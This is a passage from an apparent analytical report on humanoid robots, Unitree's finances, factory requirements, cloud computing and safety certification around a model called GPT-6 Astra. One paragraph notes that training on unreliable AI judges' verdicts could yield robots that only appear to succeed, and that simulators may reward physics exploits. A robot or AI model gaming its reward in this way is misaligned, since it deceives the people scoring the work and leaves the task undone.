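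A simulation of a house, however, also needs physical properties that photographs don't show, such as how heavy a cupboard door is, how stiff its hinge is and whether it swings shut by itself. The agent can guess typical values and vary them widely in the hope that the policy will work on the real door, or it can have a robot open the door and measure them. Guessing is easy and works well for walking. Measuring is probably necessary for plugs and laundry, where small errors in friction or softness can make the robot fail.

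Real trials would then limit how fast the loop can run. Suppose an agent has a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and a new version that succeeds 85%. It needs about 900 trials of each to detect the difference reliably. At five minutes per trial, this takes 150 hours of robot time, or 15 hours with ten robots, and someone has to score 1,800 results. A language model can attempt thousands of mathematical problems in that time, and a computer can check the answers. Larger improvements take fewer trials to detect, so the loop should be fast at first and slow down as the robot gets better.

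People can't simply hand the scoring to AI models either, because the models are too unreliable at judging assembly work. An agent that used their verdicts for training would produce robots that only look successful, such as one that holds a mug in front of a peg without hanging it up. A simulator tracks the mug's exact position, but it may reward a movement that works only because of a flaw in its physics. Wang's plan to keep people as judges is therefore sensible, although it makes people the bottleneck.

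Unitree is better placed than most companies to try this, since it makes its own robots and can run many at once. A robot that breaks during a trial also costs Unitree less than it would cost a customer. But Wang hasn't published results from the loop, such as how many engineer-hours it saves or how many rounds it takes to learn a chore, so his hopes for it rest on the success of similar methods in software.

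The loop would also have to train one policy that works in many homes. Training a separate policy for each kitchen would only reduce the work involved in the old method, and the robot would fail Wang's test because someone had prepared it for the home. The test does allow the agents to train one policy in a very large number of simulated homes before the robot leaves the factory. That needs much more computing and better simulations, and it depends on the same general-purpose models as the first route. GPT-7 would help more here if it were better at programming, even if it never became fast enough to control a robot's hand directly.

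## From capable robots to mass use

Once a robot could cope with unfamiliar homes, its maker would still have to build, deliver, install and repair a machine for every new customer and make sure it hurt nobody. ChatGPT, by contrast, ran on devices people already owned. The columnist 鸿辰 notes that there is an unknown gap between "punching through" the technical problem and making money from the result.

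### Who buys humanoids now

The bank Morgan Stanley counted about 19,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, 272% more than a year earlier. Roughly 65% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. The research firm Counterpoint, cited in Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), attributes about 9,700 robots and over 43% of the market to AgiBot, and more than 7,000 robots and about 31% to Unitree, which implies a slightly higher total of around 22,500. The two firms may differ on whether to count wheeled robots as humanoids.

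Counterpoint puts manufacturing at about 13% of shipments and warehousing at about 5%, or some 4,000 robots in six months for all the world's factories and warehouses. A university can buy a robot from its research budget even if the robot does no useful work, but a factory will only keep buying robots if they pay for themselves. Most orders are still trial purchases, according to analysts cited in 环球网's *宇树科技冲A前夕* (2026).

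According to Unitree's draft prospectus of May 2026, its revenue from humanoids rose from 3 million yuan in 2023 to 107 million in 2024 and 868 million in 2025. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, not counting wheeled models, at an average of about 158,000 yuan each. In the first nine months of that year, research and education brought in 73.6% of humanoid revenue, commercial uses such as shopping malls and exhibitions 17.39%, and industry 9.01%, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Unitree doesn't depend on a few large customers, as the top five accounted for only 12.09% of its total revenue. But more than 40% of its sales are abroad, so American tariffs or export controls could limit its sales however good the robots become.

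Prices seem to be falling fast. Unitree's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.152 billion yuan. At the 2025 average price, 7,000 humanoids would have brought in 1.1 billion, leaving almost no revenue from robot dogs, which made up 42% of the previous year's sales. If humanoids made up 60% of revenue, each brought in about 99,000 yuan. Lower prices should attract more buyers, but they also mean that revenue is growing more slowly than shipments.

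Unitree's third-quarter revenue rose 69.93% to 665 million yuan, while net profit fell 17.37% to 113 million. Research and development spending rose 250%, as Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) also reports, and equaled 19% of revenue. Inventory grew 177% to 1.019 billion yuan. Gasgoo interprets this as components stocked for upcoming orders, though inventory would also grow if robots sold more slowly than Unitree expected.

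### From 38,000 robots a year to a million

Wang has suggested that demand might be on the order of a million robots in the first year after a breakthrough. Doubling Morgan Stanley's half-year count gives a pace of about 38,000 a year. An increase of 272% means 3.72 times as many, and if that growth continued, the time to reach a million a year would be

*t* = ln(1,000,000 / 38,000) / ln 3.72 ≈ 2.5 years.

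The industry would then get there around the end of 2028, shortly after Wang's window closes. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Time to a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.72-fold | Shipments in the first half of 2026 | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | Illustration | 4.7 years |
| 1.74-fold | Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2035 | 5.9 years |
| 1.56-fold | Unitree's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | 7.4 years |

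Morgan Stanley doesn't expect the current pace to last. It estimates that about 13 million humanoids could be in use by 2035, according to China Daily's *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (2026). If no robots wore out, sales would have to grow by about 74% a year from 38,000 in 2026 to reach that total. Annual sales would then pass a million in about 2032.

The present buyers can't sustain 3.72-fold growth for long. At that rate, sales would reach about 141,000 in 2027 and 526,000 in 2028. If 65% still went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, those customers would have to take 92,000 robots in 2027 and 342,000 in 2028. Demand from robotics laboratories and dance shows is limited, so most of the growth would have to come from factories, shops and homes, which need robots that do useful work.

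Unitree's revenue growth has already slowed, from 333% in 2025 to 56% in the first nine months of 2026. In its prospectus, Unitree attributes the slowdown to a larger base, fading excitement and stronger competition. It also warns that a weaker rental market could lead to a price war, and that consumers don't yet have an essential need for such robots outside specific uses.

Production capacity is less likely to be the limit. Tesla has designed its Optimus production for a million robots a year, 环球网 reports. Unitree's target for 2026 was 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). At its first-half pace, it would reach about 14,000.

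Shipments are also a poor measure of how much robots work, because a robot in storage counts the same as one in use. In November, AgiBot proposed a measure it calls Worken, which combines the number of active robots, the hours they work without human control and how much they produce. AgiBot leads in shipments, so it would have little reason to propose such a measure unless customers had started asking how much the robots work.

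### What a production line asks for

Factory managers first ask about cycle time, the time a station has to finish its step before the next part arrives. They also need to know the error rate, the uptime (the share of planned working hours in which the machine runs) and the cost per task. Wang's 80/80 test covers only the error rate, and it allows more errors than any production line could tolerate.

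At BMW, the cycle time for one loading job is 37 seconds, according to Huxiu. A station at that pace handles about 778 parts in an eight-hour shift, so even a small error rate means frequent interruptions:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 156 | 3 minutes |
| 96% | 31 | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 8 | 1 hour |
| 99.99% | 0.08 | 13 shifts |

If a worker needs two minutes to sort out each failure, a robot with a 96% success rate takes up about an hour of that worker's shift. Each failure also holds up the stations after the robot, unless they have a stock of finished parts to work from.

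GPT-6 Astra is far too slow to do this job by controlling the robot directly. At NVIDIA's average of 18.56 seconds per decision, two decisions take longer than the whole cycle. Loading a part might need six decisions (moving above it, lowering the gripper, closing it, lifting, carrying and letting go), which would take almost two minutes. If the arm needed 17 seconds to move, each decision could take at most 3.3 seconds, so the model would have to be between five and six times as fast.

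A trained policy such as π0.5 is fast enough, and the robot could use the general-purpose model only when something unusual happened. If one part in 50 required it, the extra delay would average less than half a second per part. The unusual part would still miss its slot, but a small stock of spare parts could cover the gap.

The costs also favour this arrangement. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, Elon Musk's initial figure for Optimus, and works two shifts a day, 250 days a year, for three years. At 37 seconds per part, it would load about 1.17 million parts. Its purchase price would add less than 3 cents per part, compared with about 21 cents for a worker paid $20 an hour. But if each part needed as much computing as a successful attempt under direct control in NVIDIA's test, GPT-6 Astra would add $1.96 per part, so using it for every movement would make the robot uneconomic.

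Uptime matters more in a factory than in most other places because the machines depend on each other. At 95% uptime, a single robot loses 24 minutes per shift, or about 39 parts. Ten such robots in a row, with no buffer stock between them, would all be running only 60% of the time. At 99% uptime each, the figure would be 90%. Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that nobody has yet proved the battery life, computing speed and durability of these robots in large-scale use, and identifies the durability of robot hands as a particular weakness.

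### Robots at work

Unitree has tested robots on car production lines and in its own factories, according to Asia Business Daily. China Daily reported that in October, after the company tested GPT-6 Astra, poor efficiency and generalization still kept it from using the robots on a large scale. When Unitree published its results later that month, 财新网 wrote that the company's robots were useful mainly for shows and research and were not yet used in production on a large scale.

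According to the prospectus, as of May Unitree had not put its own general robot model into its products on a large scale and was testing it in pilot settings such as its own factories. In September it released a newer model, WLA-1.0, with 6 billion parameters and about 2,500 hours of real-robot training data. Gasgoo reports that Wang expects significant breakthroughs in 2027 or 2028, when Unitree robots with such models come into use.

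Google DeepMind announced a stronger factory result on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running the company's Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This is impressive for a real factory, where lighting and parts vary more than in a laboratory. At BMW's pace, though, the robot would fail once every quarter of an hour. Whether Mercedes-Benz could accept that depends on how easily the robot can try again, since a dropped part in a packing area causes less trouble than a jammed one on an assembly line.

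AgiBot claims 99.99% over six days on a tablet-computer line, which is close to what factories want, at least on one prepared job. Such a robot could earn money while falling far short of Wang's 80/80 test, and a robot that passed the test could still be useless on that line.

Preparing each site takes work, which Unitree plans to share with partners. Through its "Yu Chuang" programme, it aims to build up more than 200 partner companies over five years to serve customers in fields such as emergency response, city administration, industry and commerce. If robots adapt easily to new places, these partners will have less to do at each site and can install more robots. If they don't, the number of trained installers will limit sales.

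### Shops before factories

In October, Wang expected commercial services to adopt robots somewhat faster than industry. Sharpa's ice-cream robot shows why this could happen. If it makes 200 servings a day and succeeds 96% of the time, it spoils eight. The shop loses some ice cream and a few customers wait briefly, but no other machines depend on the robot, and people may come in to watch it.

Unitree's sales fit Wang's view, because commercial uses brought in almost twice as much humanoid revenue as industrial ones in the first nine months of 2025. But the commercial category includes exhibitions and shopping malls, which may use robots mainly to attract attention. That demand could fade once robots become common. Repeat orders from shops after the novelty has worn off would be better evidence.

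Sharpa plans 30,000 robots for restaurants, shops and hotels, more than Morgan Stanley's count for the entire industry in the first half of 2026. 胡's report gives no date for the plan. Xiang Shaoqing, the company's co-founder, said a robot that generalizes should be able to work without interruption and without changes to its surroundings. Hotel rooms would be a much harder test of that than more ice-cream counters.

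Factories can keep the lighting and the position of parts constant, fence off the robot and run it for two or three shifts. A robot in a small shop may stand idle for half the day, which doubles the purchase cost per task compared with one that is always busy. Shops are therefore likely to adopt robots before factories do only for jobs where mistakes do little harm and customers arrive steadily.

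### Cloud or on-board computing

Wang told the Shanghai panel that fitting every robot with a lot of computing power is a thankless task, so Unitree lets customers choose how much they want. He plans to have the robot control its movement onboard and use the cloud for decisions, which keeps the robot cheaper to buy but adds a running cost.

The panel also mentioned a third option, a computer near the robots but not inside them. Fifty robots in a factory could share one on site, which would shorten the delay and keep camera images of the production line inside the company. Many manufacturers would want that, since Wang Jian had to ask them on the same stage to share their industrial data. He considered it too early to settle the question while robots were still changing, and advised companies to use whatever works.

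A robot can work with an imperfect internet connection. If the connection works 99.9% of the time, the robot loses an average of 29 seconds per eight-hour shift, less than one BMW cycle. But a failure at the data centre stops every robot that depends on it at once. A short interruption can also ruin a long job if it makes one step fail and the robot gets stuck there, according to people in the industry cited by 定焦One.

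Chen Boyuan, founder of the AI company 逆矩阵科技, is more sceptical of the cloud. He told a conference in September that a delay of 100 milliseconds is unnoticeable in a chat window but can amount to three control cycles on a real robot, Huxiu reports. Such a delay is a good reason to keep reflexes on the robot, but it matters much less for a decision such as which shelf to clear next, so Wang's division of the work seems sound for the next few years. Xiang expects more of the computing to move from the cloud to the robots if they enter ordinary households in ten years or so. Wang gave a far shorter timetable for homes in November.

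### Accidents and safety rules

A robot injured someone at a performance in 2026, and on 2 September Yicai published an article about who should be responsible for safety. People in the industry called for guidelines for such shows and better ways to trace the cause of an accident. Shows are one of the main uses of humanoids today, so accidents at them could affect public opinion before most people have seen a robot do housework. Unitree's prospectus lists regulation, industry standards and public acceptance among the factors that could delay commercial use.

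Legs make a robot harder to stop safely. An emergency stop can lock the joints of a tabletop robot arm or cut its power, but a legged humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. A wheeled base largely avoids this, and JAKA chose one for its humanoid in the car-headlamp factory. Factories with flat floors have little need for legs, but robots in homes may have to climb stairs.

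Proving that a robot is safe takes much longer than proving that it is capable. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a model causes fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 working hours. By a common statistical rule, the maker needs about 300,000 hours without any such accident, while the 100-home version of the 80/80 test of capability takes at most 1,000 hours. One hundred robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 18 months to reach 300,000 hours. A thousand robots could do it in about eight weeks, but they would all have to be put to work before anyone knew how safe they were.

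Frequent software updates make this harder. A robot that has worked safely for 300,000 hours with one model may behave differently with the next, and OpenAI releases a new version every six to ten weeks. Makers could limit the problem with a separate, unchanging controller that caps force and speed whatever the AI model commands. But such limits also make the robot slower and weaker, a disadvantage in a factory.

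### Funding and orders after GPT-6 Astra

Funding for robotics companies fell in September, the month GPT-6 Astra was released, according to Huxiu. The model was one reason, but investors were already more cautious because commercial results lagged behind valuations and stock-market listings had become harder. Z Finance cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some listings by humanoid robot companies, out of concern about high valuations and whether revenue from government-backed projects would last. A leading brokerage told 财联社 that it had received no such instruction and that regulators mainly wanted the banks behind a listing to check companies more strictly.

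Companies that develop general robot models have suffered most from the release itself. Investors had valued them on the assumption that one could become the OpenAI of robotics, and must now consider whether OpenAI will take that role. One investor told 定焦One that a company with fewer than 1,000 AI chips would struggle to survive against the large developers. Robot-model companies can still raise some money, however. DeepSeek has reportedly agreed to lead an investment of tens of millions of dollars in Winverse AI, a new company in the field.

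Data suppliers have gained from the orders that followed the release. Before that, model companies that could not raise money had bought less data. GPT-6 Astra can also sort and label recordings, but this is expensive. NVIDIA put the cost of labelling one hour of robot video at about $88.50 with the model's highest reasoning effort, about twice the 300-yuan list price of an hour of first-person video.

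The makers of robot bodies seem to be in the best position, since they could in principle connect their machines to whichever model is best. Unitree had GPT-6 Astra play the board game Go on one of its robots without any training. But in its prospectus, Unitree also allocates 2.02 billion yuan, 48% of its planned project spending, to developing its own robot models. This makes sense if robots will still need fast models of their own beneath the general-purpose one.

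Unitree can afford to wait for large-scale demand. It held 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, mostly from its share sale, enough to cover over 14 years of research spending at the third quarter's rate. Smaller companies that rely on the next funding round may run out of money before factories start placing large orders, even if the technology improves as quickly as Wang predicts.

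Huxiu expects GPT-6 Astra to change little on production lines in the short term because of its delays and cost. Jia Peng, co-founder of the robotics company 至简动力, said in September that the model already understood space and surroundings in a general way but had no productive value yet. He is waiting for a "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's programming tool, when robots start doing work worth paying for. He expects it to take another three to five years, until 2029 to 2031.
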